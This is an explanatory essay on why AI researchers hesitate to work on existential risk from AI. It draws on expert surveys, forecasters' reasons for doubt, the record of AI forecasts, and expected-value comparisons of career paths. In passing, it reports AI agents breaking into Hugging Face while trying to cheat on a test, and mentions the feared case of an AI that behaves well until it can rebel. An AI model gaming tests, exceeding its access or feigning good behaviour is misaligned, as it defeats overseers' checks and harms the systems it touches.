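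An important problem can still be a poor choice of project. In a discussion under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one participant argued that a problem's importance depends on having a reasonable way to attack it rather than on its consequences. This fits what Gates heard from interested researchers who wanted a specific question to work on. The participant also thought extra safety work could do harm if it only helped people lobby for bad policies without making AI safer.

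Some researchers distrust the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him and Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it. Van Erven objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and thought such vague discussion distracted from more urgent problems. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about existential risk.

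Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' account of its methods that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5 per cent. The median was the same among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, so a few worried enthusiasts can't have produced it.

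That is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample, but the wording of the questions may still have biased the results. An estimate from someone who has hardly thought about the subject may be little more than a guess. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The question about priorities is less open to this problem because it doesn't ask for a probability.

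Both large surveys could also miss the views of people who ignored them. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started its survey, while Grace gives 4 per cent, which counts only the people whose answers the team used.

The two surveys are consistent. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, want more safety research, and still answer "fake news" when asked to name their greatest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger listed.

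### Four kinds of reason

The reasons researchers give fall into four broad kinds.

| Kind of reason | What researchers say | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The date is too far off | AGI is many decades away, or current methods won't lead to it | 42% of Field's respondents thought it too far away to worry about |
| The danger is doubtful | Ordinary testing, human oversight or an off switch will prevent a disaster | 43% of Field's respondents thought people overstated catastrophic risks |
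| Present harms matter more | Misinformation, misuse, bias and lost jobs are more urgent | Most greatest worries in the London survey were of this kind |
| Practical barriers | There is no suitable question, money, model or career | Almost all of Gates's 13 potentially interested researchers needed more knowledge, a specific question or an incentive |

People often combine these reasons. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has a good reason to put present harms first, and someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem has no reason to learn a new field.

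Many of Gates's interviewees doubted the danger. Some expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, because a system that ignores its users' wishes is a bad product. Others said that companies would test systems before releasing them, that designers would avoid giving AI dangerous goals, or that people have conflicting aims too and society survives. Many thought that governments or AI companies already had the problem under control. Field found that people who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work.

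But many researchers in language processing, the field that produced today's leading AI systems, already took the danger seriously in 2022. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey from that year of 327 members of the field's main association, in which 58 per cent considered AGI a concern and 36 per cent thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war.

Researchers can put present harms first without doubting future ones. Of Gates's 97 interviewees, 17 said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals, and 11 considered other large risks to humanity more dangerous than AGI. A researcher who can make a medical system less biased this year may reasonably prefer that to a small chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe.

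### Money, models and publication

Many researchers who accept the arguments still can't easily act on them. Those who want a specific question to work on should find one more easily than in 2022. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. But researchers still have to turn an area into a project, and the survey's stated motivation is that people are very unsure which areas would reduce risk most for the effort.

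Equipment is a harder problem. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a good language model with a handful of chips. A leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Companies also keep the inner workings of their best models secret. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers believe they have to join a company to study the most advanced systems, and that some feel their work matters less without access to them. The belief is partly mistaken, because some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

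Researchers who do join a company may not be free to publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Researchers who expected a refusal avoided some projects. The employee spoke anonymously and described only one company, but Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind restricted publication from about 2022, as they began to sell their products.

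Academic publishing, by contrast, is open but slow. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests AI systems, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Safety researchers who expect AGI soon often post their results online instead, and some say they are too busy to write for conferences or don't know how. This saves time but makes the field harder for outsiders to enter, since a young academic needs papers that a hiring committee will recognise. It also means fewer outsiders check the work.

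Pay and funding also discourage researchers from working on the risk. A doctoral student in computer science typically earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations outside the AI companies depend on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than 205 million dollars on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.) A researcher who disagrees with those donors about which problems matter has few other places to apply for funding. In the London survey, a majority of researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over what AI research gets done.

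Concern about reputation used to be a serious obstacle to working on AI risk. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Attitudes are changing quickly. Saphra now calls safety an extremely popular topic among students, and applications to one well-known training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Competition for places may now be a bigger obstacle for young researchers than concern about reputation.

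People already working in the field also face barriers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Participants agreed that experiments with human subjects produce valuable evidence, but lack of resources, doubts about validity, personal preferences and weak support from the research community kept many from doing them. Technical researchers valued such work less and collaborated less with other disciplines.

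None of these sources measures how many researchers would move into safety work if a particular barrier disappeared. Someone who says "I would need funding" may be politely refusing. Gates's follow-up comes closest to testing whether people do what they say, but it covers only new actions at work, which could be much smaller steps than changing fields.

### How much of the hesitation is about dates

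In Field's survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about, so this belief could be keeping up to that many out of safety work. But only 23 per cent did not agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The belief that AGI is far away can therefore explain a complete lack of concern in at most 23 per cent of respondents, and probably fewer, because some of that 23 per cent doubted the danger for other reasons.

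Changes over time also suggest that forecast dates have a limited effect on researchers' views of the risk. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. But support for prioritising safety research rose from 47 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in a similar survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), though that paper warns that different definitions of safety may explain some of the increase. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while support for safety research rose only slightly and the median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5 per cent. The surveys sampled different groups of people, so they can't show how any individual's views changed. But if researchers mainly neglected the risk because advanced AI seemed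 far off, moving the forecast 13 years earlier should have had a larger effect.

The dates researchers give also shift by decades with the wording of the question, so few people can be basing a career on them. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which such machines would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, the answers averaged 17 years away. When it asked how likely they were to exist by particular years, the answers implied 34 years. Researchers gave a date of 2047 for automating every task, but 2116 for automating every occupation.

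Believing that AGI will come doesn't necessarily make a researcher cautious. In the London survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, by 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but the great majority still named something else. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

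The timing of advanced AI does indirectly affect some of the other reasons. Researchers find it hard to think of a specific question about a machine that doesn't exist, and can't point to examples of a danger in systems too weak to cause it. Both obstacles should shrink as AI improves, even for people who pay no attention to forecasts. Every survey of general AI researchers described here predates the events of 2026. A researcher who told Gates in 2022 that the danger had no examples in existing systems could now study the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. But one who preferred another subject, or couldn't afford to leave a well-paid job, may still have the same reason.

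## Which reasons for doubt should change a person's beliefs

A researcher's preference for studying medical images is a reason not to work on AI risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to separate such reasons from evidence in his own thinking. He was taking AI risk more and more seriously, but he still hesitated to accept that AGI would probably arrive within 30 years and that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was above 15 per cent. He listed all his reasons for hesitating in an essay, and counted a reason as justified if it should change his estimate of how great the risk was or when advanced AI would arrive.

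### Feelings that say nothing about AI

Lifland rejected several of his feelings as reasons to doubt AI risk because they don't affect what AI will do. He enjoyed playing devil's advocate and found it boring to agree with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranked AI risk as the most important problem. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. He had joined the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, because he was excited about clearly saving lives. It saddened him that AI safety might do much more good than the causes that first attracted him. Such feelings can still properly affect how a person lives, including whether to have children and how much to work.

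He also noticed that he distrusted everyone who worried about AI. It seemed too convenient that the subject specialists enjoyed had turned out to be the most important in the world, and he thought other people who worried didn't know enough. An objection that applies to every possible advocate doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones. At most, it's a reason to ignore what advocates think and return to the estimate one would have made without them, not to adopt a lower one.

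Lifland's argument against his contrarian streak is weaker. He thought highly of the people in his movement, so before looking into a question he thought their view was more likely to be right than a contrarian one. But he was deferring to a group whose members had chosen to join it, and many sensible people outside it disagreed with them.

### What ignorance and resemblance can show

Lifland thought other reasons for doubt might be justified, including that nobody really knows what they are doing. Specialists disagreed deeply about how AI would develop and which research would help, and he expected much of the work of 2022 to look misguided twenty years later. But he saw that if the future is so hard to predict, early arrival is also hard to rule out. This uncertainty is a reason to spread a forecast over more years without moving it later. It is a stronger reason to doubt any particular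 safety project. Lifland concluded that people should put more effort into working out what to do, partly by trying things.

He also wasn't sure how good the long-term future would be, though he guessed it would be good on balance. By his own test, this doubt hardly belongs on the list. A bleak future would make extinction less bad, but not less likely, and it wouldn't change when advanced AI arrives. This doubt matters for choosing between causes, but very little to someone who counts only people now alive.

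Another worry was that the story of AI risk resembles a religion. In that story, a great event is coming in our lifetimes and will bring either paradise or death, depending on what we do. People like such stories, so this one may spread further than the evidence warrants. But a real technology that could kill everyone, and that people could still make safe, would produce much the same story. Lifland gave the resemblance little weight because many successful start-ups also have some features of cults.

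Lifland was also wary because Yudkowsky had sometimes been overconfident about when technologies would arrive. A reader replied that this wasn't evidence against the much milder claim that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 30 years. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had influenced the people who made the milder claim, so their estimates weren't fully independent of his.

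### When people dismiss a claim without studying it

People who worry about AI often say that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted by Lifland, replies that the critics' lack of interest is itself information. If many sensible people hear of a claim and decide it isn't worth their time, they have made a judgement about it, even if they couldn't defend that judgement in a debate.

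For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement who doubted AI risk or thought it overrated. About 60 per cent had spent no more than 50 hours on the subject. Trötzmüller, who had spent about 150 hours on it and believed the risk was substantial, found few of their arguments convincing. Some repeated objections that had already been answered, because they had stopped thinking about the subject without ever coming across the answers. The interviews are consistent with the risk being either real or imaginary, since people who stop early will miss good answers if it is real but are sensible to stop if it is not.

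Dismissal is evidence against a claim only to the extent that people dismiss false claims more often than true ones. Suppose sensible people ignore imaginary dangers 90 per cent of the time and real ones 80 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real should lower that estimate to 47 per cent after seeing one person ignore it, and to 24 per cent after seeing ten people ignore it independently. If all ten were relying on the same mocking article, their dismissals would count for little more than one person's.

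The usual objection is that such deference would block most new ideas. Nearly everyone ignores a new idea at first, so if people always followed the majority, no idea would gain its first supporters. The same arithmetic partly supports this objection. If people ignore 99 per cent of false new ideas and 98 per cent of true ones, ten independent dismissals lower the estimated probability that an idea is true only from 50 to 47 per cent.

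Lifland added that anyone who wants to achieve a lot must at some point follow an argument that many reasonable people reject, and accept that doing so may be a bad mistake. This advice is better for choosing what to work on than for deciding what to believe. A scientist, for example, can spend years on an idea while agreeing with its critics that it will probably fail.

Deferring to other people also doesn't clearly count against AI risk. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster is 5 per cent, and most want more safety research, so someone who adopted their views wouldn't dismiss the danger. One reader of Lifland's essay argued similarly that fewer sensible people reject a moderate estimate of the risk than reject near-certain doom. Lifland answered that even the moderate view was far from what the typical reasonable person believed, and that it seemed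 to conflict with how researchers and the public behaved.

### How one side can win every argument

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. He still considered the risk important and put it at about 10 per cent.

Sempere's main worry was that a small, intelligent community had spent years building the case for AI risk, while no comparable group had spent as long on the case against it. People whose first reaction is that the risk must be one in a million usually move on to something else, so even a fair-minded reader will find that the published arguments favour AI risk. A colleague in Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics.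 The colleague admitted that evolution has similar resources defending it against creationism. The imbalance therefore doesn't show that a view is false, but it does make winning the debate weak evidence that the view is right.

Sempere also noticed that sceptics tend to have different objections, so an experienced advocate can answer each one without ever facing them all together. If ten independent objections each have a 5 per cent chance of being fatal, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them is. But sceptics' objections are often not independent, and some contradict each other, such as the claims that AGI is impossible and that it will be easy to control.

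Social pressure may add to the imbalance. Sempere observed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the movement's leaders lived. He thought that removing people from their normal surroundings makes them more open to unfamiliar beliefs, true or false. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking, as saying that one hidden aim of the workshops had been to make participants frightened of AI. That is one former insider's account, and Sempere didn't necessarily expect his own bad experience at a related summer camp to apply elsewhere. People who move to the Bay Area may also become more worried because they learn more about AI there.

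The shortage of full-time critics is less severe now. Thorstad has written at length criticising the mathematics of existential risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor have helped found a research organisation based partly on their view of AI. But anyone persuaded by reading or conversation should still ask who had the time to prepare the arguments. Sempere applied this concern to his own essay too, since he had spent a few days on it and the AI safety community could easily spend weeks answering it. He suggested relying more on predictions that can be checked, first-hand experience with the latest AI systems, and people one trusts for independent reasons.

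### Long arguments from imperfect concepts

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning whose concepts don't quite fit the world. His example was the standard argument for taxing the value of land, which is that the tax distorts no decisions because nobody can make more or less land. The argument seems sound and has persuaded many people, but someone has to measure what the land is worth without its buildings, and that step could introduce distortions.

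Sempere thought much of the early case for AI risk came from imagining machines quite unlike today's. He wasn't sure which early fears still applied, such as an AI that seeks world domination or one that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The evidence since then is mixed. AI now speeds up AI research, which is a limited kind of self-improvement, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power. Sempere had allowed that AI might be dangerous in a different way than people expected.

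He also objected to drawing conclusions about the near future too quickly from claims about the distant future. An arbitrarily powerful machine might well be very dangerous, but that doesn't show that the systems of the next ten years will be. They might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did and still leave people time to adapt.

One way to allow for shaky concepts is to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be sound, and how great the risk would be if it weren't. If an argument implies an 80 per cent risk but has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were unsound, the overall estimate is 42.5 per cent. The same correction raises very low estimates, as Ord and others pointed out. Distrust of long arguments is therefore a good reason to avoid extreme estimates, and it can't justify an extremely low one.

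Sempere didn't think the gap between his estimate and higher ones mattered much in practice. His lower estimate made him slightly more concerned about other dangers, and more in favor of protections such as bunkers that would help against many of them.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted AI risk because earlier predictions had failed. One, a translator, remembered decades of claims that machines were about to take over the profession. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many older examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky thought a machine with average human intelligence was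 three to eight years away.

Recent enthusiasts have made similar mistakes. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from another anonymous site, AI Forecast Ledger, had reached verdicts on five prominent forecasts by September. Four had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

These lists can't show how often forecasts come too early, because the archive includes only predictions that failed and the ledger includes only the loudest ones. There is also a bias from timing. Until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late, even if many are.

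Forecasts of smaller milestones can be too early or too late, and lately most have been too late. According to Todd, most forecasters on one panel expected AI to reach 80 per cent success on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had already reached 100 billion in July. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027, and it did so more than a year before that date. When company leaders said "six months", a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

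These surprises don't mean the same thing to everyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about how much test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Someone who always considered the tests a poor guide can be surprised by the scores and still expect AGI to take decades. The whole forecasting record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't justify assuming that AGI will arrive later than forecasters predict.

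### Why warnings rarely pay

Lifland likes to be proved right, and he noticed that predicting an AI catastrophe is unlikely to give him that satisfaction. People who predict one will look foolish if it doesn't happen, and if it does, there may be no one left to acknowledge that they were right. He rightly rejected this as a reason to think the danger is small. But it can affect what people are willing to say, and so distort the evidence that everyone else relies on.

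Cotton-Barratt thought the same fear of looking foolish puts people off preparing for a 1 per cent chance of early AI. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *b* the reputation a person gains from a correct warning, and *c* the reputation lost through a false alarm. Warning people improves the person's expected reputation only if

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, a person can expect to gain credit by warning of it only if they would gain more than 99 times as much for being right as they would lose for being wrong. If the disaster would kill everyone, the credit for being right, *b*, is zero, so they can't expect to gain from the warning even when the chance is 90 per cent. A successful warning has a similar problem, because people prevent the disaster and then wonder why they were warned.

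This weakens Trammell's argument. If experts keep quiet because they fear looking silly, their silence is weaker evidence of whether they think the danger is real. Until recently, most academics saw alignment as a fringe subject, so this fear was probably common.

People who already worry about AI face the opposite pressure. One analysis broke the risk into a series of steps and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a fairly low estimate. A critic argued that this method is biased towards low numbers. People in Sempere's circle expected him to accept the criticism and discard the estimate, but he wanted to give some weight to both. A dramatic forecast can also attract attention immediately, years before anyone can show it was wrong.

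Fear of embarrassment is therefore a good reason to judge forecasters on many predictions together, especially ones that can be checked within a year or two, but not to adjust everyone's estimates in one direction.

### How Lifland changed his mind

In July 2022 Lifland estimated about a 20 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and his median estimate was about 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records how and why his median changed.

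| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Lifland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He assumed that people interested in AI were biased or selected towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly, but probably faster progress than he expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly spending time around people who expected AGI sooner |
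| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and a high score on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Further results from the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

His median was still 2035 in January 2026, and it moved earlier again in the spring. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35 per cent or more. In 2022, Lifland had put the chance for the whole period to 2036 at 20 per cent.

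The table gives some support to Sempere's worries about social influence. Lifland's change in mid-2024 came partly from the people he spent time with, and he no longer remembers the rest of the reason, so nobody can check whether it was a good one. In the summer of 2022, his median was about 21 years later than Daniel Kokotajlo's. By January 2026, after the two had worked together, the gap was about four years. They probably converged both because they saw the same evidence and because they influenced each other.

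But Lifland's initial suspicion of enthusiasts also seems to have misled him. He could reasonably discount the opinions of people who had chosen to work on AI, but not the test results they pointed to. He next revised his views after progress on two tests had been much faster than he expected.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, made a similar change in 2026, moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Longterm Wiki's *Nuño Sempere*, Sempere runs the group. In 2023 he gave only about a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI capable of seeking power would be feasible by 2070, so even Sentinel's earlier date was far sooner than his old estimate suggested. A group's forecast needn't match its leader's, however, and the new date doesn't show whether he still puts the risk of doom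 at 10 per cent. The revision is especially informative if Sentinel reached it independently. If Sentinel relied on the same METR report as Lifland's group, the two revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Whether the earlier doubt was unreasonable

A large change in a forecast doesn't by itself show that the old one was careless. If a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, at most two in five events given a 20 per cent chance should later reach 50 per cent, because half of those that do would happen, which accounts for the whole 20 per cent. Lifland's estimate for the mid-2030s rose from about 20 per cent to about 50 per cent between July 2022 and January 2026, which is quite an ordinary change.

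The direction of Lifland's revisions is more suspicious. From 2021 to April 2025, he moved his median forecast five times, always to an earlier date. A forecaster who expects to move a forecast earlier next time should move it now. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been 1 in 32. Lifland was probably reacting too slowly to the evidence in those years, though he moved his median later twice in 2025.

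A new forecast also doesn't show whether an earlier one was right. If AGI still hasn't arrived in 2045, Lifland's 2022 estimate will look better than his group's estimate of November 2026. Even a known outcome can mislead people about whether someone reasoned well. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) describes a 2019 dinner where OpenAI discussed the dangers of its language model GPT-2. Carlini, then a researcher at Google, went to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. The model was too weak to do harm, and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

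The fairest way to judge an old doubt is by its predictions. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought that AI had no way to "take the reins" and improve itself, and anyone who doubted AI risk mainly for that reason should now reconsider. Lifland's doubt about whether anyone knew what they were doing has held up better, since in January 2026 his 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence still ran from 2028 to 2165. Sempere's doubts about whether powerful AI would be catastrophic are harder to judge, because earlier arrival dates aren't evidence about what happens afterwards.

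## Planning a career when the date is unknown

A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2021 might have shared Eli Lifland's view at the time that AGI would probably arrive around 2060. When the student finished in 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Forecasts may change as much again, in either direction, before today's new students graduate. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk still has to decide whether to start work now or first build "career capital", the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective.

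### Working now or training first

A person can compare two career paths by calculating the expected value of each. For each possible arrival date, they multiply what the path would achieve before that date by the date's probability, then add up the results.

Suppose advanced AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving after 3 years, a 40 per cent chance of arriving after 10 and a 30 per cent chance of arriving after 25. Someone who starts working directly on the risk now produces 1 unit of useful work a year. Someone who trains for four years first produces nothing during that time and 3 units a year afterwards.

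| Path | 3 years (30%) | 10 years (40%) | 25 years (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work now, 1 unit a year | 3 | 10 | 25 | 12.4 |
| Four years' training, then 3 units a year | 0 | 18 | 63 | 26.1 |
| Four years' training, then 1.5 units a year | 0 | 9 | 31.5 | 13.05 |

The expected total for direct work is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 25, or 12.4 units. Training that triples output produces more than twice as much, although it achieves nothing if AI arrives in three years. If training raises output only to 1.5 units a year, the two paths produce almost the same total.

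The gain from training therefore matters as much as the forecast. Suppose the three-year case becomes more likely and the other two stay in the same proportion to each other. Direct work is then better only if the chance of the three-year case is above about 87 per cent with the larger gain, or 42 per cent with the smaller one.

Early work may also have more effect, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. With the larger gain, direct work is the better choice only if a unit of work in the three-year case counts more than about 16 times as much as a unit in the other cases. With the smaller gain, the threshold is only about 1.7 times.

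### What the example leaves out

The direct worker in the example never improves, but most people learn on the job. If direct work yields 2 units a year after the first four years, its total rises from 12.4 to 21.1, and training with the larger gain leads by 5 units instead of nearly 14.

In a May 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the careers organisation had urged people in 2015 or 2016 to work on AI. Many who did are now senior staff in charities, safety teams and governments. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement instead, because it suited his skills and its members could later move to whichever problem proved most urgent. He almost wishes he had followed the advice. But people who started early and got nowhere are easier to forget, so his account can't show how well the average early starter did.

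A direct worker can also train later. Suppose someone works for three years and then, if AI hasn't arrived, takes the four-year training that triples output. They produce 3 units in the three-year case, 12 in the ten-year case and 57 in the 25-year case, for an expected total of 22.8. That is not far below the 26.1 from training first, and the plan gives some protection against early arrival. It beats training first if early work counts more than about 4.7 times as much as later work, compared with 16 times for direct work without later training. The median estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 made early work count about 15 times as much, though for different dates. At that weight, working first and training later is the best of the three plans. It requires the person to be useful now and free to study again in three years.

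AI may also learn to do a trained person's work long before it can do everything else. Even with the larger gain, if AI were certain to take over both the trained and the untrained person's work on a particular date, training would be worthwhile only if that date were more than six years away.

Todd thinks partial automation often makes the remaining human work more valuable. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their employment has grown even though AI reads images well. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment rose for another 20 years, until customers moved to online banking. If safety research follows the same pattern, its skills may be most valuable shortly before AI makes them unnecessary, which would favour people who had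 finished training by then. But AI companies are trying to automate research in much less than 20 years.

Newly trained people also have to find a first job. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7 per cent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023. Safety organisations may hire differently. But if a trainee needs two extra years to find work, the expected total falls from 26.1 to 21.9 with the larger gain. With the smaller gain, it falls from 13.05 to about 11, which is less than the total for direct work.

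Finally, the example leaves out any work people do after AI arrives. If people on both paths could work at full output for two more years, direct work would add 2 units and training, with the larger gain, would add about 5. But human decisions might stop mattering before AI reaches the forecast threshold, which would leave less time for useful work in every case than the example assumes.

### Projects that take five years or more

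Toby Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be enough time, and he often meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. Afterwards he believed it was too late to write another book, but in his essay for Forethought he says he gave this argument too much weight. He reasons that a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within the five years a book needs reduces the book's value by only a fifth.

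Ord also considers people whose best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results. He guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

How much better a slow project has to be than a quick one depends on the chance that AI arrives before the slow one is finished. The table assumes that the quick project always finishes in time. The last column also doubles the quick project's value, on the assumption that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later.

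| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project keeps | How many times better it must be | If early work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, five years) | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 35% (Lifland and colleagues, before 2028) | 65% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 65% (Lifland and colleagues, before 2028) | 35% | 2.9 | 5.7 |

On the shortest current forecasts, a five-year project therefore loses at least 35 to 65 per cent of its value, compared with Ord's 20 per cent. The loss would be larger because those forecasts stop at the end of 2027, while the project would have to survive until late 2031. Ord's "about half" would then be too high, though we can't tell by how much without knowing how people's options compare.

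Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. A 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to save the project would lower the minimum loss to about 25 to 46 per cent. The answers from the expert panel that expects slower progress imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, so on its forecast a five-year project loses less than a fifth of its value.

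### Four career choices

A book has no effect until people can read it, but most careers produce something along the way. The next table applies the same three arrival dates to several career paths, using invented figures for what each yields. The last column raises the chance of the three-year case to 65 per cent and gives the other two 20 and 15 per cent.

| Path | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | Expected total | Total if early arrival has a 65% chance |
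|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work: 1 unit a year | 3 | 10 | 25 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| Doctorate on a relevant topic: 0.5 a year for five years, then 3 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Junior policy post: 0.2 a year for ten years, then 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 32 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Junior policy post: 0.2 a year for ten years, then 20 | 0.6 | 2 | 302 | 91.6 | 46.1 |
| New organisation: nothing for two years, then an even chance of 4 a year or 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 14.3 |
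| Mid-career move: nothing for six months, then 3 a year | 7.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 35.7 | 21.6 |

If advanced AI arrives early, every career path is less valuable, including direct work, so a shorter forecast hardly changes how the paths rank. It does reduce the absolute advantage of the slower paths.

The doctorate does slightly better than the four-year training in the first example, even though it takes longer, because the student does some useful research throughout. If the topic were unrelated to AI risk, the total would fall from 26.2 to 24, and the student would achieve nothing in the three-year case.

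Researchers disagree about whether a doctorate in AI is still worth starting. Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, encourages students to start one. He argues that they can commit five years to a fast-changing field because a doctoral student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, and they can move when the frontier does. He also argues that their work is worth doing this year even if AI could do it better next year, because next year's progress may depend on it. He thinks becoming an expert will take a person about as long as it always has, and that people will want human experts even if AI becomes smarter than they are.

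Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, is more doubtful about the traditional academic path. *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports a talk he gave at Stanford in June. He said that if AGI arrives within three years, the usual path from doctorate to postdoc to tenure is no longer a safe choice. He also said that a single prompt to a new model might soon produce a better result than one that took a researcher two years. He advised young researchers to choose subjects that benefit as computing power grows, and listed AI safety, interpretability and policy among the fields worth entering.

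Isola and Sohl-Dickstein disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Isola defends a doctorate as a way to learn and keep up with new research, while Sohl-Dickstein doubts its value as the first step in a fixed twenty-year plan. A student who chooses a flexible supervisor and a topic that matters soon can largely satisfy both. A student whose plan succeeds only with tenure will wait much longer than five years.

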